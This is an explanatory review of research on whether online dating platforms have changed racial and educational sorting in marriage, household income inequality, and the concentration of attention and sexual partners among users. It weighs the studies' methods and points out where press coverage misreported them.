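Hwang and colleagues conclude that the lack of a race filter is at most part of the explanation for Tinder's result. A user who would have excluded other races on Match.com has to look at everybody on Tinder, and may like someone unexpected. But MeetMe has no race filter either, and its popularity made no difference. Several platforms with free race filters show no effect, and eHarmony, which charges for one, seems to have increased interracial marriage. They also checked the filters in 2022, four years after their marriage data end, and platforms may have changed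 them in between. Tinder is also by far the most popular of these apps, and may attract a more varied crowd.

In early 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,986 white and Black Americans aged roughly 31 to 51 about the dating platforms and filters they had used and up to five of their serious relationships (marriages, engagements, cohabitation and similar commitments). Among those who had tried online dating, 59% had filtered by age, 23% by race and 15% by education. People with a stronger preference for partners of their own race were more likely to filter by race.

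People may not be honest about such preferences, so the researchers checked them with a list experiment. They showed one random group four harmless statements, such as having health insurance, and asked how many were true. Another group saw the same four and one about race. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the extra statement, and nobody has to admit to it. When asked openly, 22% said they had considered marrying someone of another race, but the list experiment suggested 62%. The researchers dropped that statement and kept four others on which the two methods did not clearly differ.

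They could then compare online and offline relationships within the same person's history, using 402 people who had each had at least two serious relationships. This removes the effect of any preference that stays constant over a person's lifetime. In more densely populated states, partners who met online were 9 percentage points less likely to be of the same race than partners who met offline. The gap disappeared for people with a strong preference for their own race. Whether they had used a race filter made no difference.

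In less densely populated states, meeting online had no overall effect on whether people ended up with a same-race partner. But people there who had used a race filter were much more likely to have a same-race partner if they met online, and almost all of this effect came from those who strongly preferred their own race. There was no such effect among people who had the same strong preference but had not used the filter. This makes sense because a Black woman in a mostly white state who wants a Black husband may know very few candidates, and a filter can find others within driving distance. In a large city, she might meet enough candidates without a filter.

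But the evidence for this is thin. The estimated effect of the filter in sparsely populated states is based on 195 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 62 percentage points. The researchers did not ask whether people had used the filter to find a particular partner, or which races they had selected. They also measured density by state, so a village in upstate New York counts as densely populated.

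The survey shows even less about education. Partners met online were 5 percentage points more likely to have a college degree, but this result is barely significant at the 10% level, and using an education filter made no difference.

The survey suggests why a platform might have opposite effects on different people. Those who don't care about a partner's race meet more people of other races, while those who want a partner of their own race can find one more easily. The overall effect depends on how many people are in each group and where they live.

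### County data and the opposite result

Ershov and colleagues measured how much people used dating platforms rather than how often they searched for them. For 2002 to 2013, they had the browsing records of 45,000 to 100,000 American households a year. For 2017 to 2023, they had two panels of people paid to share which phone apps they open. The researchers left out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Because many people use several platforms at once, the researchers combined use across all platforms and calculated the average for each county and year.

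They compared this with the makeup of the county's married couples a year later, using the same census survey as Hwang and colleagues. The survey identifies only the more populous counties, and they had data on just over 400 of them for each period.

As in their work on marriage and divorce, their instrumental variable was dating platform use in counties 20 to 100 kilometers away. To predict local use better, they also used the surrounding counties' income, population, shares of young people and women, and use of social media and streaming services as instruments. This requires the bolder assumption that none of these things affects local couples except through local dating platforms.

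In the desktop period, a 1% rise in dating platform use reduced the share of couples with the same education by about 0.03 percentage points, but had no effect on the share of same-race couples. Most of the change in education came from couples in which the wife had more education than the husband. In the mobile period, use had no clear effect on education, but a 1% rise increased the share of same-race couples by 0.064%, or a little under 0.06 percentage points. In both periods, the share of couples in which both partners worked also fell.

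Ershov and colleagues suggest that swiping has made it so easy to look at another profile that people can hold out for what they prefer, including a partner of their own race. They note that this contradicts Hergovich and Ortega. It also contradicts what Hwang and colleagues found for Tinder.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Ershov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | People who married in 2008–2018 | All married couples |
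| Platforms | Eleven, each on its own | All together |
| Measure | Google searches, by state | Visits and app openings, by county |
| Period of swipe apps covered | 2013–2018 | 2017–2019 and 2022–2023 |
| Same-race couples | Fewer with Tinder, more with Match.com and Zoosk | No change on desktop, more on mobile |
| Couples with the same education | Almost no change | Fewer on desktop, no clear change on mobile |

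### Why do the two studies disagree about race?

A dating app can quickly change the make-up of new marriages, but the make-up of all married couples changes much more slowly. In the counties that Ershov and colleagues studied, couples had been married for about 22 years on average, so most had met before dating apps existed.

This makes their result hard to believe as an effect on new couples. By their estimate, a 10% rise in mobile use would raise the same-race share of all married couples by nearly 0.6 percentage points a year later. If one in thirty of a county's married couples had wed that year, and they alone produced the change, their same-race share would have to rise by about 17 points. In the data of Hwang and colleagues, that share was already 88%, so it could rise by only 12. The effect could build up if use stayed high for several years. Otherwise, most of it must come from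 couples who divorced, died or moved.

People moving into or out of these counties seems a serious possible explanation. For a one-unit increase in app use in the model, roughly a tripling, the estimated share of same-race couples rises by 7.7 percentage points. But the share of couples in which both are white rises by 19.8 points, and the share in which both are Black by 4.4, so the combined share of same-race couples from all other groups must fall by about 16.5 points. It is hard to see how dating apps could do this within a year. A change in who lived in these counties is more plausible, and the researchers did not adjust for that. Hwang and colleagues did adjust for the racial make-up of each state.

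Their own method has a related weakness because it assumes that people lived in the same state when they married as when they were surveyed. Some people will have moved, and the data omit marriages that ended before the survey. These problems probably make the estimates less precise rather than reverse them.

The two studies' findings may be consistent for the years before Tinder. Hwang and colleagues found that eHarmony reduced same-race marriage while Match.com and Zoosk increased it. If these effects are real, they could easily offset each other in a study that combines all sites, which may be why Ershov and colleagues found no effect for the desktop period.

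The two studies disagree about the swipe apps, but their data on these apps overlap only in 2017 and 2018. The apps may have had a different effect in 2023 than in 2014. Hinge, which has a free race filter, was still small for most of the period that Hwang and colleagues studied. People who joined Tinder early may also have been more open to partners of other races than those who joined later. The published results can't be used to test whether the effect changed over time, because Ershov and colleagues give a single estimate for all their mobile years.

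People search for a dating app when they hear about it, but regular users just open it, so searches probably track new users, news coverage and curiosity. Counts of app openings include few from someone who meets a partner in the first week and deletes the app, but many from someone who swipes every evening for a year without success. A county can have a lot of app use because its residents are struggling to find partners, so more use does not always mean more couples who met on an app.

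The usage data are also noisy. In the desktop panel, half of all county-year observations came from seven or fewer households, although the populous counties in the analysis of couples will have had more. The later phone panel covers only Android users. Noise of this kind normally hides an effect and would not turn a fall in same-race marriage into a rise. The two measures also capture different things, which could matter more, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

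In Ershov and colleagues' data on mobile use, about two-thirds of app openings in the average county were for apps aimed at people who want a relationship. They classed Tinder and Bumble as casual apps, so their mobile figures mainly reflect the use of other apps. If Tinder leads to more mixed marriages and the other apps lead to fewer, both studies could be right.

The estimates for the other apps don't support this, though. In Hwang and colleagues' data, Bumble, Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and Coffee Meets Bagel all had effects close to zero. Combining them with Tinder would shrink Tinder's effect but could not produce a large effect in the opposite direction, unless these apps changed a great deal after 2018.

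Hwang and colleagues assume that, without Tinder, same-race marriage would have followed the same path in states where the app became very popular as in other states, after adjusting for measured differences. The two groups of states followed similar paths before 2013, which supports this assumption. The study also has to assume that people in different states respond to Tinder in the same way, which nobody can test. Tinder became very popular in Massachusetts, New York, Washington and California. If young people there were becoming more open to interracial marriage for other reasons, and the attitude tests did not detect this, the study would wrongly attribute the effect to Tinder.

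The main problem for Ershov and colleagues is that use in the surrounding counties hardly predicts local use. Across all counties in the mobile data, a 10% rise in surrounding use went with only about a 0.1% rise in local use. With a single instrument, the method divides the instrument's link with the outcome by its link with local use, and dividing by such a small number multiplies any error by more than a hundred. If surrounding counties affect local couples even slightly in some other way, for example because white families are moving to the whole region, the method can turn this into a large apparent effect of dating apps. The usual measure of an instrument's strength is about 2 for the race result, whereas economists traditionally want at least 10.

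Without the instrument, the estimated effect on same-race couples is one-fortieth of the size and could be zero. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that their instruments may be weak, but they point to a test that remains valid with weak instruments and rules out an effect of zero. That test also relies on the surrounding counties having no other influence on local couples, so it does not help if families are moving.

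On race, the evidence from Hwang and colleagues deserves more weight because they looked at the marriages that an app could have affected and accounted for who lived in each state. Their result also agrees with Thomas's survey comparison, which has quite different weaknesses. The effect is still small, with a wide margin of error, and comes mostly from one app's first five years. The rise in same-race couples that Ershov and colleagues report for the mobile period seems to reflect changing county populations more than changing tastes in partners.

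There is less evidence on education. Hitsch and colleagues had predicted the fall in educational sorting during the desktop period, but that finding comes from the same method as the race result, with only slightly stronger instruments. Hwang and colleagues found almost no effect for a partly overlapping period, and Lee found more sorting by education in South Korea. An American effect large enough to matter should probably have shown up in 766,000 marriages.

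### What data would settle it?

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement with data they already have. The phone panels record which app each person opened, and the census survey records when people last married. Ershov and colleagues could repeat their analysis with only new marriages, adjust for each county's racial make-up and estimate Tinder's effect separately. If the share of same-race couples still rose with app use, the explanation based on moving families would be less plausible. Hwang and colleagues could extend their data beyond 2018 to see whether Tinder's effect lasted as the app's users changed.

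Neither exercise would show which couples had met on an app. To find out, researchers would need to ask a large sample of newlyweds where they met, on which platform, where they were living at the time and which filters they had set. The Stanford surveys record how couples met, but they include too few recent couples to compare platforms.

The cleanest evidence on filters would come from an experiment in which a platform removed its race filter in randomly chosen cities, kept it in others, and asked users three years later whom they were living with. The platform would have to randomize by city rather than by user, because removing the filter for some users would also change which suitors appear to users who still have it.

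## Has online dating widened income gaps between households?

When two high earners marry, they bring both incomes into one household. If dating platforms lead to more such couples, household inequality can rise even though nobody's pay has changed.

For example, one man and one woman might each earn 100, while another man and woman each earn 20. If the high earners marry each other and the low earners do the same, the household incomes are 200 and 40. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same income and 1 when one household has all the income, is 0.33. If each high earner marries a low earner instead, both households have 120 and the Gini is 0.

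Random matching gives a result in between. In a large town with equal numbers of these high and low earners, a quarter of the couples would have 200, half would have 120 and a quarter would have 40, for a Gini of 0.25. Perfect sorting therefore adds about 8 points (0.08) compared with random matching. Economists often measure the effect of sorting this way, by randomly re-pairing the spouses in their data and comparing the resulting Gini with the actual one.

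The gap between the Gini with perfect sorting and the Gini with random matching can grow even if people choose partners exactly as before. If the high earners' pay rises from 100 to 150, the Gini is 0.38 with perfect sorting and 0.29 with random matching, so the same sorting now adds nearly 10 points. A study of dating platforms therefore has to separate changes in who marries whom from changes in pay, and then show that the platforms contributed to the changes in who marries whom.

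### A model of targeted search

The estimate that news reports most often link to online dating comes from *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.* (Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino, 2024). In the paper's model, single people choose how precisely to target a type of partner, such as a college graduate with a high income and a skilled job.

Aiming for particular men takes effort, so a woman who picks one of four men at random makes none. A woman's effort is the sum, over all four men, of p × ln(p ÷ ¼), where p is the probability that she picks a given man. If she narrows her choice to two men and picks between them at random, her effort is 0.69. If she singles out one, it is 1.39. Her search cost is this effort multiplied by a constant, which the researchers assume is the same for everyone.

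A woman's chance of finding a partner depends partly on which women men pursue. If people differ in whom they prefer (horizontal preferences), each person has few rivals and does best by pursuing the partners they like most. If everyone prefers the same people (vertical preferences), pursuing only the most desirable is risky, so people spread their attempts more widely and more rich people end up with poorer partners.

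The researchers inferred people's preferences from actual marriages. For 2008 to 2021, they used the American Community Survey to count single people aged 21 to 40 and couples of that age who had married in the past year. For 1960 and 1980, they used census records of couples who had married one to two years earlier. They grouped people by income, education, age, race and skill, with skill measured by the average wage in a person's occupation. They then looked for the preferences that would make the model reproduce the number of marriages between each type of man and each type of woman. The data were too sparse, and the Dallas Fed's supercomputer too small, to include all five traits at once, so they estimated three versions of the model, each with 54 types of men and 54 types of women, and combined the results.

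In 1960 and 1980, inequality among married couples was about what random matching would have produced. In the recent period, it was about 3 Gini points higher than under random matching. Sorting by education accounts for 0.9 points of this difference, skill for 1.0, income for 0.6, age for 0.5 and race for 0.2. The researchers conclude that increased sorting explains about half of the rise in inequality among married households between 1980 and 2020. The other half came from changes in the people available to marry and would have occurred even with random matching.

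They think the main cause was the rise in women's education and employment. Men became less likely to look for a wife who would stay at home, and both sexes increasingly chose partners with a similar education.

Sorting probably accounts for less than half of the full rise in inequality. To isolate the effect of who married whom, the researchers gave couples in every year the incomes that similar couples had in 2008 to 2019. The rise they measured therefore excludes any widening of the pay gap between, say, lawyers and cleaners.

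Nearly all of the increase must have come between 1980 and 2008, because the effect of sorting on inequality was already close to 3 points in 2008 and grew only slightly by 2021. Between 2008 and 2021, most of the researchers' measures of sorting and preferences showed no trend, although sorting by race fell a little and sorting by age rose a little.

Dating websites existed for the last part of that period, so they could have contributed. But the share of new couples meeting online nearly doubled between 2010 and 2017. If the early websites had produced most of the 3 points, this later growth should have added a good deal more.

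### The press account

In *Online dating lets us look for similar education levels*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran, Tanzi (2024) attributed the 3 points to "the predominance of online apps to find a future partner". Tanzi also wrote that Americans had increasingly married people like themselves since dating apps emerged, and that this explained half of the rise in inequality since 1980. The story merges two separate results. The 3 points come from a comparison with 1980, before dating apps existed, and the study found almost no change while the apps were spreading.

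Fox Business' *Online dating has unexpected influence on wealth gaps, research paper finds* repeated the mistake and attributed Bloomberg's wording to the researchers. Two days before the Bloomberg story, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *From Dating to Marriage* (2024) had summarized the study correctly, reporting minimal changes since 2008. A Japan Times column (2025) also described it correctly and said the researchers were surprised, because they had expected online dating to be a "turbo boost" to sorting.

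Another reason for caution about the 3 points is that Cheremukhin and colleagues reported the opposite result in a 2022 draft with the same title. In that draft, people's search for partners substantially reduced inequality compared with random matching. The model can produce either result because people who aim at richer partners create some couples with one high and one low income, which reduces inequality, while people who choose partners like themselves increase it. Which effect is larger seems to depend on details of the estimation.

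Both versions of *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.*, by Cheremukhin and colleagues, report little change while online dating was spreading, so that finding looks more reliable. The last listed revision is dated 25 September 2024, and the IDEAS catalogue of economics research lists no journal version.

### Why didn't cheaper search increase sorting?

If dating platforms make it easier to find a particular kind of partner, people should become choosier and couples more alike. Cheremukhin and colleagues simulated this by using their estimates of people's preferences in 1980 and cutting everyone's search costs to a third. People then targeted potential partners much more precisely, and sorting by education, race and income all increased. The researchers found none of these changes in marriages from 2008 to 2021, so they concluded that search costs had not fallen.

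They explain this by people's limited ability to judge potential partners. An app can show a user a thousand people, but the user still has to work out which of them would make a good partner, and people haven't become better at that. If this is right, AI dating agents could affect sorting more than apps have, because the agents would do some of the judging.

However, the study contains no direct evidence about how daters think. The researchers reached their explanation by ruling out a general fall in search costs, and several other explanations fit the same data.

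One possible explanation is that the researchers' simulation assumes too large a change. It makes finding a partner easier for everyone, and they say online dating grew from under a tenth of marriages in 2008 to more than half by 2018. The Stanford survey they cite shows a rise of only about 17 percentage points, including couples who met on social media. If the search became easier only for this additional 17% of couples, the effect on all marriages might be around a sixth of the simulated one, which could be hard to detect in yearly estimates.

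The value of marriage may also have fallen along with the cost of search. The model can estimate only the ratio between the two, so if both had halved, the researchers would have seen no change. A fall in the value of marriage is plausible because many couples now live together without marrying, which may have made a wedding less important to them.

People may also have become choosier about things that the census doesn't record. The study puts education into three broad levels and has no information on looks, politics or sense of humor. If an app helps a woman find a man who shares her politics, the couple may look no more alike in these data.

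A fourth possibility is that platforms helped people find partners with a similar education but also drew them away from the classrooms and offices where they would have met such partners anyway. The researchers tested something close to this by making it easier for people in their model to find partners like themselves, as segregated neighborhoods and workplaces might, and sorting barely changed. In their model, then, the loss of these meeting places could offset only a small drop in the effort of searching for a partner. But the researchers inferred people's preferences from whom they married, so they may have counted some of the effect of meeting places as preference.

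A flat national trend also doesn't prove that the platforms had no effect, since something else may have offset it. Ershov and colleagues' county estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that platforms reduced sorting by employment and, in the desktop period, by education. This may have narrowed household income gaps slightly. Hwang and colleagues found almost no effect on sorting by education.

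These studies differ on whether online dating left economic sorting unchanged or reduced it a little. None shows that online dating increased it in the United States.

### Smaller estimates from other studies

Most other researchers have found that changes in sorting explain far less than half of the rise in inequality. One well-known estimate was large only because of an error. *Marry Your Like* (Greenwood, Guner and colleagues, 2014) reported that random matching would have lowered the American Gini coefficient in 2005 from 0.43 to 0.34. A corrigendum (Greenwood, Guner and colleagues, 2015) changed the second figure to 0.42, which reduced the effect from 0.09 to 0.01. Online catalogues still show the abstract with the wrong figure.

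The correction also shows that changes in sorting contributed little to the trend. The Gini rose from 0.342 in 1960 to 0.430 in 2005. If the men and women of 2005 had paired up as couples did in 1960, the 2005 Gini would have been 0.429.

Eika, Mogstad and Zafar (2019), in *Educational Assortative Mating and Household Income Inequality*, came to a similar conclusion for Denmark, Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sorting by education makes household incomes more unequal in any given year, but changes in sorting had little effect on inequality over time. Kujundzic (2025), in *Educational Assortative Mating and Household Income Inequality*, found the same in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. In those countries, highly educated people became less likely to marry each other while the least educated became more likely to, and the two changes almost canceled out.

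Two recent American studies also find small effects. *Assortative Marriage and Geographic Sorting* (2025) attributes 4.2% of the rise in inequality between 1980 and 2000 to sorting, even though sorting weakened slightly over that period. This can happen because, as in the earlier example, the same sorting has a larger effect when high earners are paid more. *Marital Patterns and Income Inequality* (2026) attributes about a third of the rise between 1962 and 2017 to marriage patterns, but only 5% of that third to who marries whom.

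| Study | Country and period | Share of the rise in household inequality due to sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | United States, 1980–2020, married couples only | About half, with pay held at recent levels |
| Greenwood and colleagues, corrected | United States, 1960–2005 | About 1% |
| *Marital Patterns and Income Inequality* | United States, 1962–2017 | Under 2% |
| *Assortative Marriage and Geographic Sorting* | United States, 1980–2000 | 4.2% |
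| Eika and colleagues | Five rich countries | Very little |
| Kujundzic | Four emerging economies | Very little |

The estimates differ partly because the studies define sorting differently. Most of the smaller estimates cover only education, while Cheremukhin and colleagues also include income, skill, age and race. They find that sorting by education alone now adds 0.9 points to the Gini, close to the 1.0 point in Greenwood and colleagues' corrected figures. The two teams disagree mainly about 1960, when Greenwood and colleagues find that sorting already added 0.8 points and Cheremukhin and colleagues find that it added nothing. The comparison is rough because Greenwood and colleagues included single people's households.

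Changes in sorting are also hard to measure. If the share of college graduates among both men and women rose from 10% to 40%, random matching would raise the share of couples with two graduates from 1% to 16%, even if nobody had become more interested in marrying a graduate. Researchers can remove this effect in several ways, and Chiappori, Costa Dias and colleagues show in *Changes in Marital Sorting* (2025) that the choice of method can change the conclusion.

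Spouses' incomes are also an imperfect guide to who marries whom, because people's earnings often change after they marry. In *Are power couples driving growing inequality?*, Gonalons-Pons and Schwartz (2017) summarize their study of American couples between 1970 and 2013, which used a survey that followed the same families over time. Husbands' and wives' earnings became more alike, mostly because more wives kept working or returned to work after the wedding. Changes in who married whom played only a small part.

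Changes in income after marriage may affect the results of Cheremukhin and colleagues, even though they looked only at recent marriages. A woman who left her job when she married in 1959 could appear in the 1960 census as a wife with no income. The researchers would then count her husband as having chosen a low earner, although she may have earned as much as he did before the wedding. This could distort the 0.6 points that they attribute to income, and perhaps the 1.0 point for skill. It should matter much less for education, which rarely changes after a wedding.

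Wives' work can also reduce inequality by adding a second income to poorer households. In the corrected calculations of Greenwood and colleagues, the 2005 Gini would have been 0.429 with 1960 sorting, and 0.444 if married women had also been only as likely to work as they were in 1960. So changes in what couples do after they marry can have a larger effect than changes in sorting.

Almost all of these calculations assume that people would have the same income with a different spouse. A surgeon married to another surgeon may cut back her hours when they have children, while a surgeon married to a teacher may not. Reshuffling couples on paper misses such adjustments, and it isn't clear whether this makes the effect of sorting look too large or too small.

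### Cohabiting couples, single people and wealth

Cheremukhin and colleagues studied only marriages between men and women. They also assumed that every unmarried person aged 21 to 40 was looking for a spouse, including those who already lived with a partner. If two lawyers meet on Hinge and move in together without marrying, they share rent and two high incomes, but the study counts them as two single people still searching. Counting such couples as single could hide an effect of dating apps, especially among younger couples.

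Single people may matter even more. If the two high earners in the first example marry but the two low earners stay single, the household incomes are 200, 20 and 20, and the Gini rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Some of this increase comes only from counting households, since the low earners have 20 each either way. But they are also worse off because they need two homes instead of one.

In the American data, who stays single affects inequality much more than sorting does. Greenwood and colleagues calculated that raising the number of single households in 1960 to its 2005 level would have increased the Gini from 0.342 to 0.382, which is nearly half of the actual rise over those years. In *Marital Patterns and Income Inequality*, who stays single accounts for 95% of the contribution of marriage patterns to inequality. A dating app that left sorting unchanged could still widen income gaps between households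 if it made poorer people less likely to find a partner, or narrow them if it helped those people most.

Income is also a poor measure of what couples own. Two graduates may be much richer than neighbors with the same salaries if their parents helped them buy a house, and small differences in saving can add up over a long marriage. Wang and Keister (2026), in *Educational Homogamy and Wealth*, used a 2019 national survey to examine how spouses' education relates to household wealth in urban China. To study the effect of online dating on wealth, researchers would need to know how couples met and what each partner owned before they moved in together, but the census data behind the American estimates include neither.

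## Do platforms concentrate romantic success on a few people?

People often complain that a few attractive men get nearly all the attention on dating apps. How true this is depends on whether one counts likes, sexual partners or live-in relationships. A man might receive 300 likes in a month, sleep with three women in a year and live with one of them. Giving a like takes almost no effort, and there is no limit to how many a person can receive. Finding sexual partners takes time, and most people live with only one partner at a time. Likes can therefore be distributed very unequally even where relationships are not.

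### Who gets the messages?

Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, studied messages sent in January 2014 by heterosexual users of a popular free American dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Most people received no more than a handful of first messages. The most popular user, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504, about one every half hour on average.

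A simple count treats all admirers alike, so Bruch and Newman used PageRank, a method originally developed for ranking web pages. It gives more weight to messages from people who are themselves in demand and who write to few others. Each person's score is

1 + 0.85 × the sum of (sender's score ÷ number of people the sender contacted)

Suppose Emma's only message comes from a man with a score of 4 who contacted two women. Her score is 1 + 0.85 × 4 ÷ 2 = 2.7. Nina's only message comes from a man with a score of 1 who contacted 20 women, so her score is 1.04. Because everyone's score depends on other people's, a computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing. Bruch and Newman then ranked men and women separately. They counted replies as well as first messages because men sent over 80% of first messages, so first messages alone would have shown little about whom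 women liked.

People most often wrote to others at about their own level, but many aimed higher. On average, men wrote to women ranked 26 percentile points above them, and women wrote to men ranked 23 points above them. A man ranked 60th out of 100 would, on average, write to women ranked around 34th. The researchers acknowledge that part of this gap comes from how they measured rank, since people rank highly partly because they receive many messages.

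People were less likely to get a reply when they messaged someone ranked above them. Men were more than twice as likely to hear back from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them. The reply rate from higher-ranked women never exceeded 21%. Both men and women wrote longer messages to people ranked above them, sometimes up to twice as long, but the only men who got more replies by doing so were those in Seattle.

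This hierarchy can be consistent with Hitsch and colleagues' finding that tastes differed and competition for partners was mild. People can have different favorites and still agree that some profiles are more appealing than others. Hitsch and colleagues also calculated who would end up together, whereas Bruch and Newman measured who attracted interest, including interest that didn't lead to a relationship.

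Even a simple algorithm can produce such a hierarchy. *It takes two to tango* (Topinkova and Diviak, 2025) studied a Czech app that, according to its operators, showed users the people nearest to them. Among 2,945 users in Prague and Brno in July 2017, swipes still went disproportionately to a few people. Men pursued women who were more popular than they were, but pairs who liked each other were closer in popularity because rejection had removed many of the unequal pairs. The data did not show which profiles each user had viewed, so some people may have received more swipes because they lived in a busy district.

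### Where does the "Tinder Gini coefficient" come from?

Online discussions often compare Tinder to a very unequal economy, citing a Gini coefficient of 0.58 for the likes men receive. SwipeStats' *The Tinder 80/20 Rule*, an article on a commercial website, traces this figure to an anonymous 2015 Medium post. The blogger surveyed 27 women who had matched with his fake profiles. He used their answers to calculate a Gini of 0.58 for men and 0.324 for women, and concluded that the bottom 80% of men were competing for the bottom 22% of women.

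Each of these women makes up nearly 4% of the sample, so a few unusual answers could change the result. Women who liked an invented profile are also not a random sample of Tinder users. The post is too weak to support any precise figure for Tinder.

Hinge provides somewhat better evidence. Its engineer Aviv Goldgeier reported that half of all likes sent to women went to 25% of them, while half of all likes sent to men went to 15%, according to Global Dating Insights. If likes were spread evenly among the most-liked people and evenly among everyone else, the Gini would be 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for women and 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 for men. Any inequality within those groups would raise it, so these are minimums. They suggest that the anonymous author was right that likes are more concentrated among men, even though his data could not show it. Quartz's *These statistics show why it’s so hard to be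 an average man* suggests that women make the first move less often and are more selective when they do.

The Gini for likes also reflects luck. Suppose every man on an app is equally appealing and receives an average of one like a week, at random. In a given week, about 37% of the men will get none, a few will get three or more, and the Gini will be about 0.52. If likes are totaled over ten weeks, the Gini falls to about 0.18, because the luck mostly evens out. A Gini reported without its time period is therefore a poor measure of how unequal people's chances are.

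Inequality among men is also different from the gap between men and women, though the two are easily confused. *A First Look at User Activity on Tinder* (2016) used specially prepared profiles and found that women quickly collected many matches while men collected them slowly. That gap could exist even if all men did equally well. On the Czech app, for example, men made up 64% of users and every match involved one man and one woman, so the average woman must have had about 1.8 times as many matches as the average man.

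### Do recommendations favor popular people?

Software can make the hierarchy steeper by showing popular people more often. Celdir (2023), a dissertation chapter that became the article *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, examined this using 15 months of data on 198,857 men and 39,939 women on a South Korean platform. The platform recommended two people a day to each user, and users rated the people they saw from 1 to 5. A user whose average rating was one point higher appeared in about 64% more recommendations, after adjustment for age, sex and several other traits. Some of this difference could reflect how often people logged in, which the analysis did not adjust for.

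Popular users also accepted a smaller share of the messages they received. The rate was 7.8% for women with above-average ratings and 13% for other women. Among men, the rates were 38.7% and 45.2%, a smaller relative difference.

The platform charged for opening profiles and sending messages, so it earned money even when nobody replied. Celdir simulated what would happen if the platform chose recommendations to maximize revenue, to maximize matches, or at random.

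| How the platform chooses | Popular women's share of women shown | Popular men's share of men shown | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| To maximize revenue | 69% | 68% | 126,000 |
| To maximize matches | 52% | 66% | 157,000 |
| At random | 45% | 43% | 52,000 |

When the platform aimed for matches instead of revenue, it spread attention among more women by showing men fewer of the popular ones. These recommendations led to 38% more matches. The change made little difference for men, because popular men were only slightly choosier than others.

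Celdir concludes that some bias toward popular users can raise both revenue and matches, because random recommendations produced so few matches. But random recommendations ignore what the software has learned about individual tastes. A fairer test would keep the personal predictions and show everyone equally often. The simulation does not include that test, so we cannot tell from it how many matches a platform would lose by treating popular and unpopular users equally.

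The incentive to favor popular users may also strengthen as a company matures. In Celdir's theoretical model, a platform with room to grow favors them less, because a good record of matches attracts new users. A platform that has stopped growing has less reason to give up the immediate revenue that comes from favoring them.

### Race and the ranking

In all four cities that Bruch and Newman studied, Asian women and white men had the highest average ranks. Since women sent few first messages, the men's ranks depended heavily on whom women replied to. But many people in lower-ranked groups will have ranked above many in higher-ranked ones. In *Online Dating Markets in U.S. Cities* (2019), Bruch and Newman studied how daters divide into smaller markets, including by age and ethnicity, using conversations in which both people had written.

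A racial hierarchy can arise even if every group favors its own members to the same degree. For example, a site might have 70 white and 30 Black users of each sex, with each man sending ten messages and being four times as likely to pick any given woman of his own race as any given woman of the other. White women would then receive an average of 10.6 messages and Black women 8.6, because there are more white men. Group size may therefore explain part of white men's high rank, but it doesn't explain why Asian women, who are a minority, also ranked at the top.

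Popularity bias could let some users' racial preferences affect which profiles everyone sees. If many men pass over Black women, an app that promotes generally popular profiles will show Black women less often even to men who have no racial preference. The Korean and Czech studies did not examine race, so they don't show how large this effect is.

### Tinder and sexual partners

Likes may matter little unless they change what happens offline. The best evidence that they do comes from Büyükeren and colleagues, who used Tinder's launch through fraternities and sororities as a natural experiment. Tinder hired students to promote the app on campus. At Tufts University, some fraternity parties admitted only people who had downloaded it. Tinder's representative there estimated in 2013 that 80% of fraternity and sorority members used the app, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

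Their 1.1 million survey responses came from full-time undergraduates at about 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. About 11% of the students were members. The researchers treated autumn 2013 as the first semester after the launch, because the swipe feature had arrived in May and the Android version in July.

They subtracted the change in other students' behavior from the change in members' behavior at the same colleges. For example, if members went from 2.0 to 2.4 partners a year while other students went from 1.4 to 1.6, the estimated effect would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 partners a year. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in campus culture. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and they had followed similar trends before the launch.

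Tinder's launch increased the number of sexual partners members had in a year by 0.22, compared with an average of 1.5 for all students. If the gap in use at Tufts was typical, this amounts to roughly half an extra partner a year for each student who took up the app because of the promotion. The increase occurred at every level:

| Partners in the past year | Share of all students | Estimated increase among members (percentage points) |
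|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 67.4% | 3.1 |
| At least 2 | 26.2% | 3.2 |
| At least 3 | 16.0% | 3.4 |
| At least 4 | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| At least 6 | 4.3% | 1.5 |
| At least 9 | 1.7% | 0.6 |

The proportional increase was largest for high numbers of partners. More than half of the 0.22 extra partners were a student's fourth or later partner of the year, although such partners make up only about a quarter of all partners in the sample. The effects were larger among men.

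Büyükeren and colleagues see this as a "superstar" effect, an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. When technology enlarges a market, the people most in demand gain the most. Television, for instance, let popular entertainers reach millions of people who had previously watched local acts. Similarly, an app lets an attractive student meet people far outside his circle of friends. The comparison has limits, because a student can't date nearly as many people as an entertainer can perform for.

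Whether inequality rose also depends on the measure. The gap between students with many partners and those with none widened, but fewer members had no partner. Applying the estimated increases to the figures for all students gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.62 both before and after. This calculation is rough because members already had more partners than other students, and the result could differ for men alone. Still, it suggests that the students with the most partners gained more partners than others did, but did not clearly take a larger share of the total.

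The survey also didn't measure how desirable students were. Those with nine partners may have been the most sought after or the most interested in casual sex. The researchers found no significant difference in Tinder's effect between overweight students and others, though one might expect it to have helped slimmer students more if looks had been decisive.

The launch also caused harm. The share of members reporting a sexual assault in the past year rose by 1.9 percentage points; the average among all students was 8.7%. Chlamydia diagnoses rose by 0.6 points from an average of 1.3%, though part of that rise may reflect more testing, since more members also got tested for HIV. Members' mental health improved slightly on average, most clearly among women. One explanation suggested in the study is that the extra attention made women feel better about themselves.

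### Did other students lose out?

These results compare members with other students, who could also download Tinder. If the app gave other students more partners too, the comparison understates its effect. If the app instead shifted partners from other students to members, the comparison overstates its effect, and the app may have created little new activity overall.

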